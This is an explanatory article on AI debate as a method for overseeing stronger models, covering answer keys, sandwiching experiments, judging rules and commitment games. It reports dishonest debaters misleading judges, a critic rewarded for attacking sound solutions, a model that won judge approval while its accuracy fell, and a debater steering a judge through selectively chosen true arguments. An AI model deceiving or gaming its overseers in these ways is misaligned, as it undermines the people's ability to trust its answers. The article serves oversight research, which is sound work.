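# How to judge whether an AI debate has reached the correct answer

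## What an AI debate is and what it means for one to succeed

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue about the answer to a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which is right. Each system earns a reward for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Other researchers have since tried it with human debaters and with language models, both to get answers and to train the models that give them.

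The judge's decision, called the verdict, can be wrong. A wrong verdict can be hard to detect because debate is meant for questions whose answers the judge cannot check alone.

### The problem debate is meant to solve

Developers train many language models partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare a model's outputs and training makes the well-rated kind more common. RLHF depends on raters who can tell good output from bad. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks an AI system for a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, so the reader's rating is a poor guide for training. This is an instance of scalable oversight, the problem of giving a system accurate feedback on work that its supervisor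 could neither do nor check.

Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. The easiest are those the person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image. Next are tasks the person cannot do but can still judge, such as making a strangely built robot do a backflip. Harder still are tasks where an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken, and the person might not be able to tell. Someone then has to criticise the criticism, and so on. Debate continues this process until it reaches something the person can judge.

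They compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to the move, and the two copies can play to the end of the game, when the novice only has to see which side has the higher score.

### The game and its central claim

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to leave the other's false statements unchallenged.

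Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training game, so a verdict both settles one question and changes how the debaters will argue about the next one. Once training is over, the system can state its answer without a debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A second game in the same paper shows why someone might believe this. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal a single pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to invent something else that fits everything said so far, while Alice only has to find one flaw in his story that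 the judge can see. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult. But a photograph of a cat is a favorable setting for the honest debater, and they say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

If the claim is true, training should favor honest debaters. This prediction relies on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. For example, when all drivers keep to the right, nobody gains by switching alone. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They reason that a debater who lies against a capable opponent keeps losing to refutations, and so would do better by telling the truth.

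They raise several doubts about this themselves. Real systems only get near the best possible play, and debaters near an equilibrium may not behave like debaters at it. Training could also cycle. Both debaters could become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. Some questions also require weighing many pieces of evidence together, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. A stricter requirement than equilibrium is that honesty be a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol with a worst-case guarantee of that kind for a restricted class of problems.

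### Alaska or Bali

The best-known example in the 2018 paper is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would choose Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then says that the traveller cannot go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time, so the judge would now favour Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge would favour Bali again.

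At each stage, the judge could reasonably have thought the question was settled. After the opening answers, the judge did not know about the passport, and after Alice's objection, the judge did not know about the expedited service. The debate is therefore supposed to continue, however sure the judge feels, until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Even after Bob's last reply, nobody has said when the trip begins. If the flight leaves in ten days, two weeks is too long, and Alice could win by pointing this out. The judge can therefore trust a verdict for Bali only to the extent that Alice would have found such an objection if there were one.

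The debate also leaves out many points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasant in summer. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible points and counterpoints as a tree that is too large to show in full. A debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each picks the best reply available, so the path is evidence about the whole tree. With weak debaters, the path may show little more than which points they happened to think of.

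Suppose Alice opens with Alaska, Bob replies with Bali, and Alice then changes her answer to Hawaii, which is warm and, for an American, needs no passport. Under the rules she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The verdict shows that Bob's answer beat Alice's first one, but Hawaii may still be the best holiday of the three. Training should correct this, since a debater who keeps losing with Alaska should learn to open with a better answer.

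### Who chooses the sides

Irving and colleagues stress that neither debater in their game has to lie, since both choose what to argue and may agree. In their experiment, however, they had one debater argue honestly and the other lie. They reasoned that if the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play well would learn to be honest.

Many later experiments assign sides too. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took questions about short stories, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and gave each debater one of the two to defend. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Assigning sides is convenient because exactly one debater defends the answer marked correct in the answer key. It also changes what lying means. *AI Debaters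 are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a "lying" debater in such an experiment is one who defends the answer marked wrong, whether or not the debater believes it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, let one debater argue for the answer it would have given anyway and assigned its opponent the other answer. They call this open debate. It is closer to real use, where a system gives the answer it prefers, but the opponent must still attack that answer when it is correct.

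In a proposer-critic debate, one system writes a solution and another assesses it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the solution or reject it, and both systems can win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two roles to train a model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge in place of human raters, but rewards the critic differently. The judge votes eight separate times, and if six votes favour the solution, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the critic is rewarded only for votes against the solution, it has an incentive to attack sound solutions as well as faulty ones, even when its prompt tells it to confirm correct work.

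To measure what an opponent contributes, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, a single AI system or person argues for one answer and nobody argues back, though the judge may ask questions. In the original form, the consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so a judge who ignored the consultant and guessed would be right half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which one expert of unknown honesty faces one person who cannot check what the expert says. In a milder version, open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer.

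### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who reports that debate "worked" may be answering any of these questions:

- Was this verdict correct?
- How often are the protocol's verdicts correct? (The protocol is the fixed set of rules: who speaks, when, about what, and how the judge decides.)
- Does the protocol reward truth over falsehood?

A yes to one of them does not give a yes to the others, as a few invented cases show.

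Suppose two AI systems debate whether a footbridge can carry a crowd. Alice says it can and gives a sound calculation. The judge cannot follow the calculation but sides with her because she writes like an engineer. The verdict is correct, but the judge would also have sided with a debater who wrote the same way and got the calculation wrong. One correct verdict is therefore weak evidence about the protocol that produced it. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that their judges got wrong and attributed 13% of them partly to the judge deciding on superficial behaviour.

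A reliable protocol can also produce a wrong verdict. Suppose a protocol for contract disputes gives the correct verdict 95 times in 100. In today's debate, the honest side overlooks the one clause that settles the matter, and the judge reasons well from what both sides said but decides wrongly. The protocol still has a good record, but the losing party can't tell from that record that their verdict was one of the wrong ones.

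If a hospital accepts every answer a single AI system gives about drug interactions, and the system is right 97 times in 100, then 97% of the verdicts are correct. But the hospital would have accepted the answers just as often if the system had lied. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, deliberately build this problem into a protocol named OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the AI system. They found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct one on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. On accuracy alone, OpenTrust would beat serious protocols that have weak judges, although it involves no oversight.

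Finally, suppose a noisy judge of difficult tax questions picks the correct side in only 60 out of 100 debates. One verdict from this judge is too unreliable to base a tax return on, but a debater would still win more often by defending the true answer. If debaters can choose their sides, training therefore pushes both of them towards the truth, and once both give the true answer, the judge has no false one to pick. This depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. If all 40 are in debates about pensions, training teaches the debaters to tell the truth about everything except pensions.

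The question about reward is the hardest of the three to answer by experiment, because it concerns what debaters would do if they played to win, and debaters in an experiment may not play especially well. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed stronger deceptive arguments. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that what ultimately matters is how debaters would behave once training had settled, which their untrained debaters could not show. When they trained a model in 2026, the version without a critic won increasing approval from the judge while its answers became less accurate.

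*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) puts the question about reward in mathematical form. In its main case, a judging rule's error is the probability that the wrong side wins when both sides know the rule and play to win. In the running example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists who know the full history argue opposite sides, and each must submit four examples, which the politician can verify. One side has 32 examples to draw on and the other has 8, so both can submit four, and doing so doesn't show which side is right.

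The politician can still learn something by adding an arbitrary preference, such as one for countries with seven-letter names, because the economist with more examples is more likely to be able to meet it. In the most extreme version of this rule, the politician would rank every possible set of four examples at random, publish the ranking before the debate, and give the win to the economist with the higher-ranked set. An economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 different sets of four and one with 8 can make 70, so the economist with 8 would hold the best set in about one in 500 debates. The reason for any single verdict would be absurd, since the spelling of a country's name has no bearing on wages. But the rule works very well for rewarding the side with more evidence, provided that neither economist can get a fabricated example past the politician.

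A debate can reach the correct verdict and still change the judge's opinion on a subject that was not being debated. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many true arguments that would win, and can choose among them for its own purposes. For example, a debater who correctly argues that a medicine is safe might draw every example from one manufacturer's trials. The judge would then reach the correct answer about the medicine, but would also form a good opinion of the manufacturer.

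## Establishing the correct answer before scoring the debate

To measure how often judges are right, an experimenter first needs an answer key, which records the correct answer to each question. The judge decides without seeing the key, and the experimenter then compares the verdict with it. If the key is wrong, the experimenter will mark a correct verdict as a mistake and may also accept a wrong one.

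### Where answer keys come from

Some keys are mechanical, meaning a computer can apply them without anyone's opinion. Elasky and colleagues used two such keys in their proposer-critic debates. Their programming problems came from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it gives the right output on a set of test cases. Their logic puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. An answer is correct only if it exactly matches a hidden grid. For mathematics problems, the usual check is whether the final number matches. Mechanical keys are fast and treat every answer alike, but test cases cover only some of the inputs a program might meet. A program that fails only on the input zero will pass if no test case uses zero. CodeContests+ revises an older collection, using new test cases from a language model that catch more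 wrong programs and fail fewer correct ones.

Questions about a text that the judge cannot see have an answer key because other people can read the text and check the answers. The story questions that Michael and colleagues used come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Bowman (2023) explains in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that his group also checked that a person with a minute to search the story would not find the answer. But stories leave room for interpretation. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) give 93.5% as the best known score for people with no time limit in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Even careful readers therefore differ from the key on about one question in fifteen, and we cannot tell from the score alone whether the readers or the key were wrong.

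Exam questions and puzzles have a key because whoever wrote the question also wrote down the answer. This works even when nobody else can solve the puzzle. A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) mentions someone who got the language model GPT-3 to guess the solution to his own mystery story, which no human reader had worked out. But the writer's answer may not be the only good one. If a puzzle asks what follows 2, 4, 8, its author may have 16 in mind, because each number doubles, but 14 also fits, because the steps between the numbers grow by two. Questions can also contain simple mistakes. Bowman and colleagues used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions taken mostly from practice exams, and believed they were the first to put its questions to people. Their trial runs turned up recurring formatting errors, even though MMLU was already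 two years old.

For questions at the edge of a science, the answer key may depend on agreement between experts. Bowman describes GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions written by people with PhD-level training. Other experts in the same subfield could answer them, while scientists from other fields did poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Expert agreement thus provides answers that a judge cannot simply look up. But experts who learned from the same textbooks can share an error, and keeping only the questions they agree on leaves out the disputes that people in the field would most like to settle.

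Finally, experimenters can write the labels themselves. In the cat-or-dog game of Irving and colleagues, the experimenter picks a photograph and knows which animal it shows. Nobody would dispute that label. But if experimenters label newspaper headlines as fair or misleading, a judge who disagrees with them counts as wrong, even though the disagreement may only be a difference of opinion.

### When the key is wrong

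The best-documented case of a faulty answer key comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers used widely to compare models. Each problem comes from a real repair to an open-source Python project. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the code without seeing the tests that decide whether the fix is correct. OpenAI meant the set to be a clean version of an earlier one, so it had engineers review 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

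OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of those problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a fix for three, so a model can fix everything the description asks for and still fail.

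The 138 problems were the ones that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. A problem with broken tests is likely to end up in that group, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the other 362. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty even after three experts had checked every problem.

Suppose a proposer submits a good fix for the first of those problems, the critic agrees with it and the judge accepts it. All three are right, but the fix fails the tests, so the experimenter records an error by the judge. A judge who rejected every fix it could not follow would have scored better, so narrow tests favour suspicious judges over accurate ones.

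Errors in the answer key distort the results even when they favour nobody. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the key is wrong on 10% of questions at random, and a judge is actually right 90% of the time. The judge matches the key when both are right (81% of questions) or both are wrong (1%), so the judge's measured accuracy is 82%. A judge who is actually right 80% of the time would score 74%. The measured gap between the two judges is therefore eight points instead of ten, and even a perfect judge would score only 90%.

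A model may also have seen the correct answers in its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A debater that has memorised the answers in this way can identify the right side without working it out, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a debate would go on a new question.

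### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A grader whose answer key contains only the final answer would give this student full marks.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe the same problem in trial debates about mathematics. They told the judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct, and models often reached a correct answer through steps that made no sense. The models might have memorised the answers, so the team collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, but the same thing happened.

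Scoring by the final answer alone is a particular problem for debate, because a critic usually attacks an answer by attacking a step. If the critic finds a real error in a step and the judge rejects the solution because of it, both have reasoned well. Yet if the final number happens to match the key, the verdict counts as wrong. Elasky and colleagues suggest giving marks for individual steps instead. The critic would then get credit for finding the error, but someone would have to write the marking scheme and decide whether each step earns its mark, so scoring would depend partly on opinion rather than being purely mechanical.

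### Sandwiching

An experimenter can ask experts for the correct answer when they know it. But debate is meant for questions that exceed the available expertise, so an experiment should show whether people can manage without experts. Cotra proposed a design in which experts supply the answer key but don't help the participants. She called it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts. Her main example was health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on more medical writing than an ordinary person ever reads, but its advice was less reliable than a doctor's. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get good advice from it without a doctor's help.

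Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. Non-experts work with the model, using the method under test, until they are convinced that it performs well. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then examine the result and compare it with what they could have achieved by supervising the model themselves. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the method and start again. The researchers want a method dependable enough that non-experts get it right at the first attempt, because nobody could correct them if the system surpassed every expert. Debate is one of the methods they propose to test this way. They consider debate a demanding test, because even a normally helpful model has to mislead people when it defends a wrong answer.

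Their own experiment was simpler. Participants chatted with a single AI assistant about MMLU questions, or about QuALITY stories with a five-minute limit per question. No experts took part because both question sets already had answer keys.

| | People alone | Best result by the model alone | People with the model | Estimate for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90% |
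| QuALITY, five minutes | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than either did alone, but well below the experts. The 90% in the last column is the MMLU paper's estimate of what a committee of experts would score, not a measured result.

Bowman and colleagues also departed from the design in two ways that affect how to interpret the results. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, so people could learn how best to question the assistant. Someone supervising a superhuman system would not get this feedback. They also excluded one of the five participants in each of the two tasks, because these two people scored 84% and 89% without assistance and so knew more than the model. The design requires participants who know less than the model, but excluding those who know more makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't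 help.

The experts' check at the end matters because non-experts who are convinced they have succeeded may be wrong, and without an answer key they would not find out. The researchers combined the participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. On the MMLU questions where the vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

It can also be hard to say who the expert is. A commenter on Cotra's post gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner doesn't know how to secure what they want, and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what that is. The right person to check the contract would be a business owner who is also an expert in contract law, but there may be no such person. Cotra asks what happens once a model is better than every human at something like picking stocks. She starts by assuming that methods which have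 worked in many sandwiching experiments have a good chance of continuing to work. This is reasonable, but no expert could confirm it at that point.

### Knowing more and thinking better

In 2018, few AI systems could out-argue a person about anything. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, which is called an information gap. The debaters' extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning. The hidden photograph and the hidden story are examples.

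The alternative is a capability gap, where debaters and judge see the same material but the debaters are better at the task. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the judges could read the whole problem and proposed solution, but they were weaker models that scored lower than the debaters when working alone. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In other pairs, the difference was less than ten percentage points.

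A judge who lacks information needs different help from one who lacks skill. Suppose the question is whether a character knew about the murder in a story the judge can't see. An honest debater can quote the line in which she hides the knife, and the judge, who reads as well as the debater does, needs nothing else. If the question is whether a chess position is winning, the judge can already see every piece, so the debater has to explain why a move works and the judge has to follow the explanation. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on story questions shrinks when the judge can see the passage. This suggests that debaters in those experiments helped partly by finding relevant text for the judge.

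The information gap between debaters and judge also closes during a long debate. Bowman points out that debaters who quote the story in every turn will eventually have quoted all of it, and the judge can then read the story and ignore the arguments. His group also had to keep judges off the internet, where the stories are freely available. A time limit like the one in the sandwiching experiment avoids the quoting problem, because participants have the whole text but not enough time to read it.

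A capability gap has a different weakness, which is that a small model judging a large one may fail in ways that a person judging a superhuman system would not, and the reverse is just as possible. A superhuman debater would probably have read more than the judge and also reason better, so success across one of these gaps is weak evidence about the other. Questions like those in GPQA are closer to real use, because a judge from another field lacks both the facts and the skill to apply them.

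### The unseen coin

An information gap works only if the debaters can close it honestly. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that the judge never sees. If an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it only to the debaters and writes "heads" in the answer key, the key is correct. But one debater will argue for heads and the other for tails, and neither can say anything the other cannot match. The judge will be right half the time, however good the debaters are.

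The evidence that debaters reveal must be something they cannot fake. In the photograph game, that evidence is a pixel from the picture itself. Often nobody needs to reveal the pixel. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it is brown, he can reveal it and win, so his failure to do so is evidence that she is telling the truth. For debates outside the laboratory, Bowman suggests links to scientific papers, or code that the judge can run. But if the decisive fact is in a company's private records and the company won't open them, the judge cannot check it.

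### Questions that have no key

Most questions people would want to ask a superhuman adviser have no known answer when they are asked. A forecast can eventually be checked, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was sound. If a judge concludes that a drought is 70% likely and it rains, the judge may still have weighed the evidence correctly. A research plan may never be tested at all, because a laboratory that rejects a proposal on the basis of a debate's verdict doesn't run the experiment and never learns whether the proposal was good.

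Questions about values are even harder, because people may disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Another commenter on Cotra's post observes that people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice, but doesn't expect them to agree on what it means for an AI system to do good. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could believe debate works for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They propose choosing a subject where people's unaided answers are prone to bias, and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias. For example, if judges give a lighter sentence to a defendant with a familiar-sounding name than to another defendant in an otherwise identical case, the two sentences can't both be right. Comparing them can reveal an error without an answer key, but it doesn't show which sentence was just.

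One response is to define the correct answer in such cases as what people would judge it to be. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes this view in its mathematical model. Its example is a language model that drafts a long legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but whether a clause is right depends on how people, and ultimately a court, would interpret it. The paper represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box in the theory of computation that answers any question immediately. A problem is then a long procedure that consults the oracle at some steps, and the correct answer is whatever the procedure would produce if someone carried out every step.

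Under this definition, a judge can reach the wrong verdict, because nobody has time to carry out every step of a long procedure and the judge sees only a small part of it. The model also allows for people who answer inconsistently. The correct answer is yes if the whole procedure would give yes more than two-thirds of the time, and no if it would give yes less than one-third of the time. The model doesn't cover questions in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that debaters must be able to set out their reasoning in a form that careful human analysis, however long, could have judged.

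People can be wrong even after careful analysis, which is a problem if the correct answer is defined as the one they would reach. A bridge can fall down even if every engineer would approve it. Bowman worries about blind spots, topics or kinds of argument that people keep misjudging however much training they receive. Under this definition, a blind spot that everyone shares couldn't be detected, because the mistaken answer would count as correct.

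*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds the objection into its own model, in which a person questions a single AI system. Every statement is true or false from the start, and the person may make mistakes when checking it. In the paper's example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any clashes. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and compares it with fixed records of speakers and rooms. If there are 200 requirements and one clash, a single check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it, so the organiser needs many checks. The organiser may also misread a room number. The oracle model cannot express the fact that the clash exists whether or not anyone notices it.

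To get this gain, Zhang and colleagues exclude statements that have no definite truth value, which probably rules out questions about values. They also need an estimate of how often people make mistakes when checking, which requires cases where someone already knows the answer.

The appropriate definition depends on the question. For the contract, human judgment is a sensible standard because it will settle any dispute. For the bridge, it is a poor one because the load the bridge can carry does not depend on what anybody thinks. Many real questions combine both kinds of question. Whether a city should build the bridge depends on whether it will stand, which has a definite answer, and on whether it is worth the loss of a park, which may not have one.

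### Keys are scarcest where debate is most needed

Elasky and colleagues say they used code and ARC puzzles because the answers can be checked, unlike those in the subjects they care about most. Even among checkable tasks they had little choice, because most of the benchmarks they surveyed were either too easy for current models or had unreliable labels.

Testing debate on the questions with the best answer keys creates a selection problem for the evidence as a whole, because these are the questions where debate has least to offer. If a program can check an answer, a developer can train a model on the program's output without a debate. Cotra makes the same point about Go, where the rules determine who won and that signal is enough to train a superhuman player. Questions with good answer keys may also differ from the rest in ways that affect how well debate works. For example, a bug in a program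 usually appears on a particular input, so a critic can name the input and the judge can try it. A badly designed study may have no single flaw that is so easy to point to.

Bowman hopes to avoid this problem by training judges on many subjects with known answers, then moving them to harder subjects where the answers are unknown. He calls it a big open question whether the judges' skill would carry over.

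Mathematics may offer a way to test this, because it has some problems whose answers are hard to check and others whose answers are easier to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model also translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original claim, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, the two may not match. But this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

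An experimenter could therefore hold debates about the ordinary written versions of such proofs, some with errors added, and withhold the Lean versions as the answer key. The judges would face arguments about as hard as those that debate is meant for. However, the set would contain only proofs that a model had managed to formalise, which may well be those with the clearest steps.

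## Rules for the judge of a single debate

A judge who cannot see the answer key needs rules for deciding who won a debate. These rules should lead to a correct verdict and teach the debaters to argue honestly, but some proposed rules serve one purpose at the expense of the other.

### The most useful true statement

The sample instruction in the 2018 paper is to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The statement has to be true because a debater could otherwise invent a fact that seems to settle the question. It also has to be useful, or a debater could win by reciting facts that nobody disputes, such as that Bali is an island.

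The instruction leaves the judge to decide whether offering a new argument is more useful than pointing out a mistake in an old one. Irving and colleagues say that the behaviour of imperfectly trained debaters will depend critically on this choice. A bigger difficulty is that the judge often can't tell which statements are true. The other rules give the judge something easier to look for.

### When to stop

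Under the 2018 rules, a debate ends when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, as in the holiday example. It does not end just because the judge feels sure.

Later experiments suggest that judges do stop debates too early when allowed to. Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to end a debate. In 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning behind the change.

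Those judges had some incentive to hurry. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Raising that probability from 80% to 85% added about 0.09, which was more than the penalty for one extra round but less than the penalty for two. The researchers penalized extra rounds because debaters with unlimited time could have quoted the whole story. They suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind.

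A losing debater has little reason to resign and may keep talking in the hope of confusing the judge, so experiments usually limit the length of a debate. More rounds also do not help every judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates of up to six rounds on questions about stories, with language models as judges. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after that.

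Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether a debate has gone on long enough by asking for the judge's opinion at several points. If the last few statements are still swinging the judge from one side to the other, the debate has not settled the question. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

### One flaw is enough

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) proposes drawing on the rules of competitive debate, where speakers lose credit for leaving an argument unanswered. Under the 2018 design, however, a debater may ignore nine of the opponent's ten arguments and win by showing that the tenth is wrong.

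Treating one unanswered flaw as decisive keeps debates short. The debaters can go straight to the point they disagree about most, instead of working through the whole tree of points and counterpoints as they would if they had to answer everything. A liar then has to make every supporting claim defensible, because the opponent will attack the weakest one.

Judges may find this rule hard to apply. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate in which Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge may still be tempted to believe the convincing one.

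Honest debaters also make mistakes, so Michael and colleagues asked their judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked correct, rather than to punish exposed lies as heavily as possible. The judges still usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, which sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In 8% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. At least one honest debater had lied deliberately, thinking it would help.

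The rule causes the most trouble when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose Alice argues that someone set fire to a warehouse on purpose. Her evidence is that the door was unlocked, the owner was in debt and the alarm was off. Bob replies that people often forget to lock doors. He is right, but Alice didn't need the unlocked door to prove arson by itself. If his reply wins the debate, nobody can win with a case of this kind.

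Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point. Bob can then attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated it. Suppose the odds of arson are 1 to 4 before anyone looks at the evidence, and Alice says that each of her three facts doubles them. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. To win, Bob has to show that one of the facts should less than double the odds.

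But Alice could be right about each fact and still wrong about the total. If the alarm was off because the owner couldn't afford to repair it, the debt and the alarm are partly the same evidence. If together they double the odds only once, the probability falls to 50%. So Bob must be able to challenge how Alice combines her points as well as the points themselves. Irving and colleagues say such challenges work when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it is unclear whether they work in general. They also note that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and want experiments before anyone relies on such debates.

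### Committing in advance

Under the 2018 rules, a debater who switches to a different argument loses, as Alice did when she changed her answer to Hawaii. This is meant to limit how many different stories the opponent has to refute.

Irving and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to name a digit from a few of its bright pixels, chosen at random. With six pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could fake a pixel.

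In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the judge decided only which of the two named digits fitted the pixels better. In the other, the liar did not commit to a digit and won if the judge named any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player's win rate without commitment | Honest player's win rate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
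| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

If the digit is a 4 and the liar has committed to 9, the honest player only needs pixels that distinguish a 4 from a 9. Without the commitment, the same few pixels have to rule out every digit except 4. The liar could still choose any of the nine wrong digits at the start, because the researchers played a separate game for each one and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies succeeded.

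Commitment also made the order of play matter less. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 81.5% of games when moving second and 67.4% when moving first. With commitment, it won 90.4% when moving second and 87.4% when moving first.

The players were strong for such a simple game because they chose their moves with a search program that could test each move on the judge itself. The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not point to a dark area where an 8 would have a stroke. Holding a player to a claim is of limited use if the rules exclude the evidence that would refute it.

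Debaters can also make commitments in words. If Alice says that a long mathematical proof is wrong and has to name the first mistake, she accepts every earlier step. She then cannot reject one step after another as Bob defends them. But words are less exact than pixels, so a debater can commit to a sentence and leave its meaning ambiguous.

### Admitting ignorance

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to settle. If debaters can win only with a definite answer, they will give one even when they don't know, and the judge won't be able to tell. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can show the ignorance is justified. Without this condition, a debater could win any debate by saying that nobody knows.

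A board game shows how a debater might meet the condition. Suppose the question is who wins from a certain position, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to settle. They play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question; otherwise, Alice has shown that it couldn't.

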